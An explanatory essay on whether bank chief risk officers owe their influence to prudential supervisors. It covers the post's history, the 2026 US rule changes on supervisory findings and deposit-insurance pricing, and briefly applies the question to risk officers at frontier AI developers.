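# How bank risk officers depend on outside supervision, and what that means for AI developers

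## The bank risk officer, the supervisor and the claim that links them

A chief risk officer (CRO) is an executive who measures and limits the risks a firm takes but does not run the businesses that take them. Most large banks have one. Banks are also subject to prudential supervision, in which officials with access to inside information continually oversee individual banks and can demand changes to keep them solvent. A common account of the CRO's authority is that the officer can object to profitable business, and expect the bank to listen, because a government supervisor may raise the same objection and back it with penalties. Clifford Rossi, a former CRO at several large financial institutions, called this backing "air cover" in American Banker's *The Next Big Challenge for Bank Chief Risk Officers*, and thought that risk managers had lacked it for many years before the 2008 financial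 crisis.

The account is plausible, but a chief risk officer also has a board, a chief executive and a personal reputation to consider, and any of these could have the effect that the account attributes to the supervisor.

### A loan book over its limit

Suppose a bank's board has capped commercial property lending at 30 percent of all loans. The property team finds a portfolio of office loans for sale at a good price. Buying it would add several million dollars a year to profit but raise commercial property's share of loans to 33 percent. The team wants the deal, and its bonuses may depend on it. The chief risk officer's staff work out what the bank would lose if office values fell sharply, and report that the purchase would break the limit. The chief risk officer can then oppose the purchase, propose a smaller one, ask the team to sell other property loans first, or take the matter to the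 chief executive or the board's risk committee, which may raise the limit.

Real banks divide the work roughly this way. William Hartmann, then CRO of the Cleveland bank KeyCorp, explained in Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) that the board's risk committee decided how much risk each business line could take and that he turned the decision into controls. Paul Reynolds, his counterpart at Fifth Third in Cincinnati, monitored eight categories of risk, sent his committee a monthly dashboard and spoke to its chair about every other week. Most of this work is measuring and discussing risk. Kevin Blakely, an earlier CRO of KeyCorp, argued in American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* (2007) that the best risk managers have the authority to say no but rarely use it, because risk-takers who see their data make the right decision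 anyway. An outsider therefore learns very little from counting vetoes, since a CRO who never blocks anything may be either powerful or ignored.

The CRO's post is part of a scheme that bankers call the three lines of defence. The first line is the business units, including the property team, which take risks and manage them day to day. The second, run by the CRO, is an independent risk function that monitors and challenges those units. The third, internal audit, checks the work of both and reports to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) dates the scheme to the late 1990s or early 2000s and cites a 2021 survey of audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in which 96 percent of financial institutions had adopted it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The critics he cites worry in particular that the second line is too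 close to the people who make the profits, often lacks the expertise to challenge them, and may see only what they choose to show. Two of these critics, Arndorfer and Minto, proposed in 2015 to add a fourth line of supervisors and external auditors. Their proposal assumes that the internal lines need outside help, which is close to the claim at issue here.

### Regulation and supervision

Regulation means general rules that bind every firm in a class. One such rule, the capital requirement, sets the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from its owners, who bear losses first. The bank in the example can calculate whether it would still meet its capital requirement after buying the office loans.

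Supervision deals with this bank and this purchase. An examiner is a supervisor's employee who inspects the bank, sometimes working from an office inside it. The examiner can ask why the bank overrode its own limit, even though no law sets that limit at 30 percent. If the answer is poor, the supervisor may issue a supervisory finding, a written demand that the bank correct a weakness. US agencies call this a matter requiring attention (MRA). If the bank still does nothing, it risks an enforcement order, which legally binds a bank or a person and carries penalties if breached.

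The United States uses both regulation and supervision to oversee risk officers. After the crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the Federal Reserve wrote regulations under it. These originally required banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee of the board, and banks with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Robert Burns, an official of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told Bank Director that he cared less whether a bank had "a committee with a certain name" than whether its directors could oversee management. Asset thresholds can't settle that question, so supervisors have to examine the bank.

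### Authority, influence and independence

In ordinary speech, "authority" can mean several things. Formal authority is what the rules entitle a risk officer to decide, block or escalate. Influence is how often the officer's objection changes what the firm does. Independence means that the people whose risks the officer judges don't control the officer's reporting line, pay or dismissal. In the office-loan case, a CRO has formal authority if bank policy lets the CRO veto the loan, influence if the bank drops or shrinks the loan after the CRO objects, and independence if the head of property lending has no say over the CRO's bonus.

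A bank can have one of these without the others. In *Reporting for duty*, an article from the time of the subprime losses, the group CRO of a global bank said that he reported to the finance director and that the reporting line was "largely irrelevant", provided the CRO sat on the group management board and the board took notice. The article also cited Goldman Sachs, whose head of risk reported to the chief financial officer and which had so far written down less on subprime mortgages than most of its peers. Goldman was only one firm at one moment, however, and a lucky or clever trading position would produce the same figure. Randall Kroszner, a former Federal Reserve governor, wanted risk functions to have both independence and stature, according to a conference report from the Chicago Fed (2010). Banks were slow to make their risk functions independent, and *Board Governance*, from the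 Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, singled out two areas where they still fell short of regulators' post-crisis expectations: board approval of the CRO's appointment and pay, and direct reporting lines to the board.

Formal structure can also fail, because a veto doesn't help a risk officer who has the wrong numbers. JPMorgan Chase had a board risk committee and a CRO in 2012, when a London unit lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, told senators that the unit had misinformed senior management, which had then misinformed the committee.

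### How the post spread

James Lam, the first CRO, chose the title himself, and no supervisor had asked for his appointment. He had joined GE Capital Markets Services, part of General Electric's finance arm, and needed business cards. He told Insurance Business, in *A risk manager's rise to the C-suite and the boardroom*, that his boss had no title in mind and invited him to pick one, so he adapted "chief information officer", which was then coming into use. *Organizational responses to risk* (2009) puts his appointment in 1993.

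Some bankers did the work of a chief risk officer before the title existed. According to American Banker's *New World, Old Think for Risk Control?*, Dan Borge, whose career at Bankers Trust began in 1978, designed one of the earliest models of a whole firm's risk and spent much of each day on the trading floor asking about positions. The title first appeared in that newspaper in 1996, and for some years it often meant little. American Banker described the first generation of chief risk officers as people with spreadsheets whom dealmakers outmanoeuvred. By its count, five of the 25 largest US commercial banking companies had a risk officer with a firm-wide remit in the executive suite in about 1997, seven in about 2002 and 19 at the end of 2006.

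So the post had become normal at the biggest banks before the crisis and well before any American rule required it. The reason is disputed. Lam credited pressure from shareholders in The CFO's *Rise of the chief risk officer*. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Dobbin, Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung, connected the appointments to policies that regulators introduced around the turn of the century to control risk-taking. Pernell said in a University of Toronto account of the research that chief executives promoted their risk experts to show that they were complying. J.H. Caldwell, a Deloitte partner, said in 2007 that regulators had "pushed and prodded" banks towards integrated risk management for at least a decade.

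One comparison from that year fits Caldwell's view. American Banker read the early-2007 filings of the five large Wall Street investment banks, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Bear Stearns, and found no executive-level CRO at any of them. But Caldwell also blamed a "trader's mentality" at such firms, and a count of job titles can't show whether regulators' prodding or traders' habits made the difference.

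Among listed banks more widely, the post spread quickly during the crisis years. Bank Director's *Risk Management Tops Audit Committee's Stress List* (2011) reports a survey of bank audit committee members and chairs that the magazine conducted with the accounting firm Grant Thornton in the second quarter of 2010. Among respondents from listed companies, 71 percent said their bank had a CRO, up from 40 percent in a survey three years earlier. The two surveys may not have reached the same banks, so the size of the increase is approximate. (An American Banker column later wrongly attributed the 2010 answers to chief executives.)

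The survey predates the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed in July 2010. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) points out that the Act's text did not mention CROs. The Federal Reserve proposed requiring them in December 2011, and the requirement took effect in January 2015. Of the 23 banks in the paper's sample that were above the $50 billion line throughout, 19 already had a CRO when the Act became law. Regulation cannot explain those appointments, but supervision might. American Banker's *Don't Bank Too Much on the Chief Risk Officer*, the column with the misattributed survey, said that banks were reacting to regulators and governance watchdogs who treated the absence of a CRO as a warning sign. But the boards of 2010 had also just watched other banks fail, and 82 percent of the survey's respondents believed that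 the crisis had increased their own risk as audit committee members, so either motive could have produced the rise.

Many smaller banks still have no chief risk officer. In Bank Director's *2026 Risk Survey* (2026), 54 percent of respondents said their bank had one, and at 81 percent of those banks the officer reported to the chief executive. The 54 percent figure does not imply a decline from 71 percent in 2010, because the earlier figure covered only listed companies.

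### Three versions of the claim

"CROs depend on supervisors" could mean that supervision explains why the post exists. That isn't true for Lam, but it probably is for some of the banks that appointed CROs in the 2000s. If firms with little or no supervision created the post just as readily, that would be evidence against this explanation.

The claim could mean that supervision explains why a bank listens to its chief risk officer (CRO). Rossi had this version in mind. He says regulators stepped back as markets heated up before 2008, and that senior managers at several firms that later failed, including Lehman Brothers, largely ignored a CRO who disagreed with them. The sequence fits the claim, but booms make everyone less willing to listen to a risk officer, whatever examiners do. A good test would be to follow the same bank as supervision tightened or loosened and see whether the CRO's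 objections succeeded more or less often. Influence is hard to observe from outside, so this version relies heavily on interviews, such as those behind *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, which distinguishes risk functions that advise on strategy from those that seek control over it.

Or it could mean that the bank ends up safer. This is the version that matters to the public, and it does not follow from the other two. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin concluded that banks which appointed CROs under regulatory pressure later held more of the new and risky derivatives. If they are right, outside pressure created the post and the bank became less safe. An influential CRO can also argue for taking more risk at a better price.

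The versions of the claim are easy to confuse when reading a study. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that requiring banks to appoint a CRO did not reduce their risk, and on some measures risk rose. This is weaker evidence against the claim about safety than it may seem, because only four banks in the sample had to create the post, and all 23, including the 19 in the comparison group, were supervised before and after. The study tests the effect of a compulsory appointment and provides little evidence about what a CRO could achieve without supervision.

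### The rival explanation

The main alternative view is that a CRO's authority comes from inside the bank, through a board that wants to hear bad news, a chief executive who backs the officer in disputes, and the officer's own skill. Rossi held much of this view. In the article in which he praised the regulators' air cover, he wrote that governance rules guarantee a minimal structure and work only as well as the board and chief executive want them to. He would have relied more on financial incentives, such as charging riskier banks higher premiums for deposit insurance, the state-backed guarantee of deposits.

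The column *Don't Bank Too Much on the Chief Risk Officer* argued that the chief executive is the real chief risk officer (CRO), since only the chief executive can approve the risks in the strategy and set the culture. It quoted Warren Buffett's view that a chief executive must not delegate risk control. Blakely, who had been a CRO, described CROs whom the chief executive "overruled or undercut". Consultants interviewed by Banking Dive said the courage to oppose senior colleagues was crucial for a CRO. Board support, which may be the source of a CRO's authority, seems limited. In American Banker's *It's Their Job to Worry*, 26 percent of the risk managers surveyed called their boards highly responsive to risk concerns.

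Some statistical evidence also supports this. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* reports lower risk at banks that voluntarily set up board risk committees before Dodd-Frank, especially where the members had more risk expertise. It finds no reduction at banks that the Act forced to set one up. This could be because a committee reduces risk only when the board wants it to. It could also be because cautious banks are more likely to set up committees, in which case the committees themselves may have no effect.

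The rival explanation is hard to test because supervisors influence boards as well as CROs. Tapestry Networks' *Evolving expectations for bank directors* (2018) quoted a bank chair who said regulation had changed how the board viewed risk and how much it would tolerate. A director in the same discussions complained that regulatory business had pushed strategy and succession planning off the agenda. A CRO at that chair's bank might truthfully say that the board's support mattered most, even if supervision had partly produced that support. Testimony about who supported the CRO therefore won't settle which explanation is right. More useful cases are those in which supervision changed but the board and chief executive did not, or in which a firm built a strong risk function without a supervisor.

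### Why the question arises for AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. The AI-lab risk officer, whatever their title, is the person who has to apply that policy when a worrying test result arrives shortly before a lucrative release. This officer is in much the same position as the CRO with the office loans, because the revenue is easy to put in a budget while the harm is only a probability. The officer needs either stop authority, meaning the power to halt a training run, release or use, or enough influence that others halt it on the officer's advice. Schuett proposed in 2023 that AI companies appoint a CRO and adopt the three lines of defence. Based on public evidence, neither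 the large technology companies nor the smaller AI laboratories had done so at the time. How much appointing a CRO would help depends on why bank CROs are heard. If their influence comes mainly from boards, chief executives and their own skill, a developer can supply most of what is needed alone. If they are heard mainly because an examiner may ask the next question, a developer that copies only the post will benefit much less than a bank does, unless some other outsider, such as an embedded evaluator with employee-like access, can fill the examiner's role.

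## What the law gives the risk officer and the supervisor

American law requires large banks to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) with a direct reporting line to the board, but it does not let the CRO block a deal. The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, as published in eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (version of 10 July 2026), applies this requirement to any bank holding company (the parent company that owns a bank) with at least $100 billion of assets. The CRO must have experience of managing risk at large, complex financial firms. The CRO oversees the setting of risk limits across the company, checks that the businesses keep to them, and must report weaknesses and emerging risks to the board's risk committee. The CRO answers directly to both that committee and the chief executive, and the company must set the CRO's pay consistent with an objective assessment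 of risk. Lexaris' *12 CFR Part 252* lists a separate subpart for holding companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion of assets, and CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, gives the same wording on pay and reporting there.

The risk committee matters as much as the reporting line. Its chair can't have worked for the company in the previous three years or be an immediate family member of a recent executive. The committee must also review reports from the CRO at least every quarter. A chief executive who wanted to hide the office loans from the directors would have to persuade the CRO to leave them out of a report that federal rules require.

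All this protects the CRO's independence but adds little formal authority. Regulation YY makes the CRO responsible for "resolving risk-management deficiencies in a timely manner" but doesn't give the CRO power to order a business to stop. It does require senior management as a body to approve any product that could significantly affect the bank's liquidity, meaning its ability to pay what it owes on time, before the bank launches it. European rules go only slightly further. The European Banking Authority's governance guidelines allow, but do not require, a bank to give its head of risk a veto over decisions taken below board level, provided the bank writes down the veto's scope and the appeals procedure.

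Practitioners seem to have accepted this. Eric Holmquist, a consultant and former CRO, told Banking Dive that current thinking is that the CRO should "lead by influence, not by authority", although people once thought the post carried a veto.

### Appointment and dismissal

Regulation YY also doesn't specify who may fire the CRO. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, partly fills the gap. Under its "heightened standards" of 2014, the board or its risk committee must approve the appointment, removal and pay of a large national bank's chief risk executive. The standards are guidelines, but Congress let the agencies demand a remediation plan from a bank that falls short of such guidelines. They cover banks with $50 billion of assets or more. In December 2025, the OCC proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion, which would exempt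 most of the banks now covered. The standards were still unamended in September 2026, according to a client alert from the law firm Crowell, *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

Other jurisdictions regulate how the post is filled or vacated. The European Union's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 forbids a bank to remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board directors who oversee management. Since 2016, the United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime has required regulators to approve a person before they can perform the "Chief Risk" function at a bank. Under governance principles published in 2015 by the Basel Committee, in which the world's main bank supervisors agree common standards, the board or its risk committee should approve a CRO's dismissal. The bank should also disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.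 The principles don't bind anyone until a country adopts them.

These texts give the board most of the control over dismissing the CRO. The EU directive and the OCC guidelines both protect the CRO from the chief executive by leaving the decision to directors, and neither gives the supervisor a vote. Basel comes closest, but it only has the bank discuss the reasons with the supervisor. On job security, then, the law fits the rival explanation, that a CRO's authority comes from inside the bank, better than the claim that CROs depend on supervisors. A determined board can also protect the CRO without any rule. James Lam told Banking Dive that when he chaired the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, he sought a written commitment that the chief executive couldn't hire or fire the CRO, or change the CRO's pay, without the committee's approval.

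The law does connect the officer to the supervisor directly in two places. Regulation YY requires large foreign banks to have a CRO for their American operations, who must meet regularly with the Federal Reserve Board and report material risks to it as well as to the bank's risk committee, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The section on domestic holding companies has no such clause. A federal statute also bars an insured bank from firing an employee for telling a banking agency about a possible violation of law or gross mismanagement. This protects a CRO who reports a crime, but it is less clear whether it protects one who thinks 33 percent in commercial property is too much.

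A rule that requires a chief risk officer doesn't ensure that a bank has one. Banking Dive reported that Silicon Valley Bank, which had $212 billion of assets, had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, before it failed in March 2023.

### Examine, approve, penalize

Supervisors have far more formal authority than CROs, starting with a legal right to the bank's records and staff. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (July 2026), Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, points out that an investor reading a bank's balance sheet can see what share of its assets is commercial property loans, but not how carefully the bank checked the borrowers or what has since happened to the buildings. Examiners can find out both. Dedicated teams monitor the largest banks continuously, while smaller banks get a full examination every 12 or 18 months. Law360's *Regulators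 Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks* reported in September 2026 that a new interagency rule may move nearly 200 more banks to the 18-month cycle.

Unlike British supervisors, American ones don't vet every new CRO. But a bank in trouble must notify its agency before adding a director or senior executive, and the agency can object. Banks also need approval for mergers and new branches. An agency can refuse a merger because it doubts the bank's "managerial resources", and Tarullo observes that banks may attend to supervisors' complaints much more diligently around a merger application, because a delayed merger can fall apart. A CRO's reminder about an unresolved complaint should therefore be most persuasive when the bank has an application pending. Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Take Steps To Refocus Supervision* describes a milder incentive of the same sort. In October 2025 the OCC proposed a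 faster licensing track for banks with less than $30 billion of assets, which would exclude banks under certain enforcement orders.

Supervisors gained the power to penalize in stages. In the nineteenth century the OCC's main legal sanction was to close a national bank, and it could do so only if the bank broke the statute. An examiner who objected to a practice that was imprudent but legal had to rely on persuasion. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, could at first do little except withdraw a bank's insurance. In 1966 Congress gave the agencies the power to order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice and to remove officials responsible for certain kinds of misconduct. In 1978 it widened the removal power and added fines, which the agencies can impose on individuals as well as banks. For reckless conduct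 that forms a pattern, causes more than a minimal loss or enriches the wrongdoer, the statute's base figure is $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation.

A CRO who objects to the office loans can cite any of these powers when arguing against them, but can't use the powers. How persuasive this is depends on how likely the supervisor is to act, and in 2026 the American agencies changed the conditions for acting.

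### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a rule that defines an unsafe or unsound practice in regulation for the first time and sets a common test for supervisory findings, or MRAs. The rule and the agencies' reasoning appear in the Federal Register (2026). To issue an MRA on prudential grounds, examiners must now show that the bank departed from "generally accepted standards of prudent operation". They must also show that the departure materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or that under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions it could reasonably be expected to cause such harm or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. An enforcement order based on an unsafe practice requires the same kind of departure, but sets a higher standard for future harm, which must be "likely". Examiners can also issue an MRA for an actual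 violation of banking law without having to show actual or expected financial harm.

The rule counts damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk as financial. American supervisors rate banks on those five things plus management, in a system known as CAMELS, and Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* points out that the definition omits only management. Ignoring the CRO is a management failing, so under the new rule it can support an MRA on prudential grounds only if the examiner can connect it to one of the other five.

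Not all of the recent changes have the same legal standing, and several are still proposals.

| Change | Standing in early October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OCC and FDIC tests for unsafe practices and MRAs | Final, effective 2 November 2026 | Federal Register |
| OCC manuals that apply those tests | In force since 27 August 2026 | Crowell |
| Federal Reserve's similar limit on MRAs | Guidance, revised April 2026, no rule announced | Crowell |
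| OCC limit on MRAs for minor legal violations | Proposed 1 September 2026 | Crowell |
| Revision of CAMELS ratings | Proposed 19 May 2026 | Federal Register |
| Wider use of the 18-month examination cycle | Final, September 2026 | Law360 |
| Regulation YY's $100 billion line for the full standards | In force in the text of 10 July 2026 | eCFR |

### The office loans, step by step

Suppose the bank whose board capped commercial property at 30 percent of loans is a large national bank. The chief executive sides with the property team, and the bank buys the portfolio over the CRO's written objection. The OCC examines the bank in early 2027, under the new rule.

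Before the purchase, the CRO could already tell the chief executive that examiners would be able to read the objection and ask why the bank went ahead. That gives the CRO some leverage, since few executives want to explain why they ignored a warning. But the purchase broke no law, so the examiner has to decide whether it was imprudent by general standards. The agencies declined to list those standards and left the matter to examiners' judgment. They did confirm that a single transaction can be enough for a finding of unsafe practice. In their example, a bank buys a loan portfolio with a weakness likely to cause a material loss, and the decision to buy it would be part of the unsafe practice.

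The mildest result is a "supervisory observation", which means the examiner thinks the bank overrode its limit carelessly but doesn't expect material harm. The bank owes no action plan and needn't show the observation to its board. Examiners can't track whether the bank follows the advice, or upgrade the observation to an MRA merely because the bank ignored it through several examinations. The agencies refused a commenter's request to allow such upgrades, saying the bank should exercise its own judgment. The CRO can now say that an outsider shares the concern and that it may count in the next rating, but this is a weak threat. Crowell expects most findings to take this form, and advises banks to keep tracking observations and to record whether they fixed the problem, fixed it in their own way, or accepted the risk within their board-approved risk appetite. That advice helps the CRO a little,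 because a portfolio above the board's limit is outside the approved appetite until the directors vote to raise the limit.

Suppose instead that office values are already slipping. A further fall is reasonably foreseeable, and if it would materially damage the bank's capital, the examiner can issue an MRA. The bank must then take corrective action, the finding goes to the board, and examiners check that the problem is fixed. This greatly strengthens the CRO's position, because the chief executive can no longer treat the dispute as a difference of opinion between two executives. The CRO's own analysis may have helped the examiner justify the MRA. Examiners need "objective facts and sound reasoning", and an estimate of losses under falling office prices helps provide both. A complaint about sloppy procedure would be much less useful to them.

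The threshold for material harm is lower for riskier and more complex banks, and examiners look more closely at their individual business lines. At a small community bank, examiners would usually consider the loan book as a whole, so the same excess might produce only an observation.

Even an MRA isn't an order. Failing to fix one isn't in itself an unsafe practice. The OCC's new manual requires examiners to close an MRA once they have confirmed the fix, without waiting to see whether it lasts. But if the problem returns, they must label it a repeat finding, which makes escalation more likely.

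Examiners also score each CAMELS component and the bank as a whole from 1 (best) to 5. They keep full discretion over these scores, and may still mark down management for how the bank treated its CRO, even where that treatment couldn't support an MRA. A poor score raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and can give the supervisor a say over new directors and senior managers. It can also cause the parent company to lose its "well managed" status, which it needs to own an investment bank without restrictions. So the CRO can tell the chief executive that the office loans may interfere with plans unrelated to property. This threat, too, is weaker than it was. The Federal Reserve revised its separate ratings for large holding companies in 2025, and Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* expected more firms to count as well managed as a result.

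If losses become likely, the agency can issue a cease-and-desist order, and the CRO can then point to the legal penalties for disobeying it. The agencies set no percentage for "likely". It means more than speculative or merely possible, but the probability needn't exceed half. The chief executive and directors also have their own reasons to listen, because the agencies dropped individuals from the final rule. They reasoned that one person's misconduct would rarely do material harm to a large bank, so the new definition would have let almost everyone at such a bank escape. Individuals therefore stay under the older judicial test, which requires only that imprudent conduct could expose the bank to abnormal loss. To remove someone from banking, an agency must also show misconduct, a harmful effect or personal benefit, and culpability. In this one respect, an executive who overrules the CRO,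 or a CRO who keeps quiet, may be easier to act against than the bank.

An order can also restrict a bank's growth. The best-known case is Wells Fargo. In February 2018, after scandals over the bank's treatment of customers, the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, and it didn't lift the cap until June 2025. A bank under such a cap can't buy another loan portfolio unless it shrinks elsewhere, so the heads of its other businesses will want the underlying problem fixed as much as the CRO does.

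The CRO's warnings grow more persuasive at each step, but they are most useful before the purchase, when the order and the cap are remote possibilities that the chief executive will discount. The new rule leaves these sanctions intact but makes them more remote by making it harder for examiners to take the first few steps toward them.

### What the officer can't say in public

If a risk officer loses an argument inside the bank and the dispute involves the examiners, taking it outside is mostly illegal. Examination reports and supervisory correspondence are confidential, and a bank has generally needed its agency's permission to disclose them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026), the FDIC and the OCC proposed in the summer of 2026 to allow disclosure without prior approval in some circumstances. Comments were due on 5 October, and neither proposal was final by that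 date. Nothing in the law firm's summary suggests that the change would let a chief risk officer tell a newspaper about a matter requiring attention (MRA).

The case for confidentiality is that a bank that feared publicity would be less candid with examiners, and that a leaked criticism could start a run on deposits. But confidentiality also deprives the CRO of an ordinary source of leverage. The CRO can tell the board that the supervisor is worried but can't tell shareholders or depositors, so the supervisor is almost the only outside ally the law allows. Confidentiality also makes a CRO's influence harder to measure, since outsiders rarely see the findings.

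### The dispute over discretion

The OCC and FDIC argue that examiners made poor use of the freedom that the new rule takes away, spending too much effort on policies and paperwork and too little on the financial risks that bring banks down. One supporter of the rule complained that broad use of MRAs had moved decisions from public rulemaking into private supervision, one bank at a time, and the agencies generally agreed with the rule's supporters. The American Action Forum, a think tank, wrote that MRAs are informal but "often operate as de facto mandates". The OCC expects banks to save more than $100 million a year from receiving fewer of them. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, wrote that the rule gives banks more of the responsibility for managing downside risk. Inside the bank, much of that responsibility belongs to the CRO.

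Opponents replied that waiting for probable harm means waiting too long. They argued that weak policies and controls are early signs of financial trouble, and that banks might now improve their results at the expense of controls. The agencies answered that nobody had shown that weak policies and controls predict financial trouble, and that the claim didn't match their experience. They offered no data to support this answer. The OCC also concedes in its own cost analysis that a narrower test could delay the discovery of problems and in extreme cases contribute to a bank failure, though it considers this unlikely.

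Both sides cite Silicon Valley Bank. The agencies argue that the new test would have let examiners act there, because throughout 2022 a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable and the bank was vulnerable to one. That seems right, but the case is easy to diagnose in hindsight, and the bank's supervisor was the Federal Reserve, which didn't join the rule.

Tarullo defends discretion on different grounds. A bank supervisor can't measure the chance that a bank will fail the way an environmental regulator can measure what comes out of a chimney, so regulation has to rely on substitutes such as the capital requirement. A bank can satisfy the substitutes while its real risk rises, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because a new line of business grows faster than the rule writers expected. The bank with the office loans might meet its capital requirement comfortably at 33 percent,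 and perhaps at 50. In Tarullo's view, supervisors need judgment because their job is to catch what the rules miss, and so preserve the balance between lending and safety that policymakers intended.

Tarullo is much less sure that supervisors exercise this judgment well. The three large banks that failed in the spring of 2023 seem, with one possible exception, to have complied with capital and other requirements for most of the period that official reviews covered, and the supervisory shortcomings lasted for years under appointees of both parties. He blames the structure of the job. Senior officials and Congress can't easily tell whether line examiners are doing good work, so the agencies try to control them through standard procedures, which discourage the independent judgment that justifies having examiners. The procedures also burden banks with unnecessary demands. The agencies make a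 similar complaint about these demands, but Tarullo draws a different conclusion. He fears that supervision will fail when leaders prevent examiners from addressing hidden problems, and that it will occasionally fail even when they don't. He looks to better expertise and incentives as remedies, and thinks that artificial intelligence may eventually be the best hope.

Tarullo's doubts matter as much for the CRO as for the examiner. If supervisors often miss what matters, a CRO can't rely on their backing even when the law gives them broad authority. A CRO with a sound objection may find the examiner busy with the bank's documentation. The agencies could fairly argue that their rule gives the remaining MRAs more weight, and the change may do little harm to a CRO who has solid estimates of a large loss. It is riskiest for a CRO who sees a bad practice early, before anyone can show what it will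 cost.

The change also makes the claim testable. From 2 November 2026, the CRO of a large national bank will have the same legal post and access to the board as before, but the OCC's examiners will have less room to criticise the bank. New York's state supervisor has announced no change to its practice, according to Crowell, and may still write a formal finding where a federal examiner would offer an observation. If CROs depend on supervisors for their influence, those at national banks should start losing arguments that CROs at New York-chartered banks still win. The comparison will be imperfect because federal agencies also examine the New York banks and have been cutting staff and revising ratings at the same time.

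## Why outside backing could matter: capital, deposit insurance and credible threats

Lenders watch most of the companies that borrow from them. If a manufacturer's risk manager warns that a new plant could bankrupt the company, and the lenders hear of it, they will charge more for the next loan or refuse it. The chief executive therefore has a financial reason to take the warning seriously. A bank borrows too, largely from depositors, but an insured depositor has little reason to withdraw money even after learning of a warning from the bank's chief risk officer (CRO), because a state fund guarantees the deposit. Much of the economic theory of bank supervision starts from this difference. The main models contain no CRO, but they suggest when executives would have reason to heed a CRO's objection.

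### Deposit insurance as a put option

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price on a set date, whatever it is worth then. Merton (1977) showed in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees* that deposit insurance has the same structure. Acker and Jacewitz explain in *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* that the insurer in effect promises to buy the bank's assets at the next audit for the amount the bank owes. If the assets are worth A and the insured deposits are D, the insurer pays max(0, D − A), the shareholders keep max(0, A − D), and the depositors get D either way.

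Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, funded by $92 of insured deposits and $8 of its owners' money. If it holds safe loans, the owners still have $8 at the audit. If it instead buys loans that are equally likely to be worth $120 or $80, the average is still $100, but the owners end up with $28 half the time and nothing the other half, which averages $14. Their extra $6 is the insurer's expected loss. A CRO who opposed the second portfolio would be right about the risk, but following that advice would leave the owners $6 worse off on average.

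People take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard. This is a reason to doubt that a good board can supply all the authority a CRO needs, because a board that understood the CRO's analysis perfectly and served its shareholders faithfully might still want to make risky loans.

Real shareholders also lose a bank's future profits if it fails. Rochet (2005), in *Prudential Policy*, cites work by Hellman, Murdock and Stiglitz in which raising the value of those profits makes a bank more careful. Insurance also doesn't cover every deposit, and uninsured depositors can discipline a bank by withdrawing their money. Wolff, in *Banking and finance*, reports that depositors pulled $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023. But that discipline came in a single day, too late to help anyone inside the bank win an argument about its investments.

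Merton's approach also gives the guarantee a fair price. With interest rates at zero, the price is

G = D·Φ(−d₂) − A·Φ(−d₁), where d₁ = [ln(A/D) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here A is the current value of the assets, σ is their yearly volatility (how much their value tends to move), T is the number of years to the next audit and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Acker and Jacewitz put banks' average capital at about 9.5 percent of assets. For a bank with that much capital, an assumed volatility of 5 percent and a year until the audit, the formula gives a fair price of about 4 cents per $100 of assets. Doubling the volatility raises the price to about 79 cents, and then doubling the capital lowers it to about 6 cents.

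With the original 5 percent volatility, moving the audit from 12 months to 18 roughly doubles the annual price of the insurance, because the bank has longer to get into trouble before anyone can act. This overstates the effect of a longer examination cycle, since banks also file detailed reports every quarter, but it shows why an insurer values inspection.

If premiums followed the formula, the CRO would have a strong argument, because a riskier portfolio would cost more to fund from the first day. Acker and Jacewitz report that in 2023 the FDIC charged banks between 2.5 and 42 cents a year per $100 of the base it uses. On a $100 billion base, each cent adds $10 million a year. The range of rates is wide enough to matter if a bank's premium rises with its risk. *How Do Government Guarantees Affect Deposit Supply* argues that fees stay low as a bank gets riskier, so the subsidy grows and the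 bank has reason to attract more insured deposits, even at higher interest rates. In that case, the insurance helps the head of the risky business more than it helps the CRO.

Charging riskier banks more for deposit insurance, as Rossi wanted, would reduce that advantage. Rochet thinks banks would still need supervision, because when deposits are insured, someone has to watch the bank on the insurer's behalf, even if the insurance is priced correctly.

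### Who acts for the depositors

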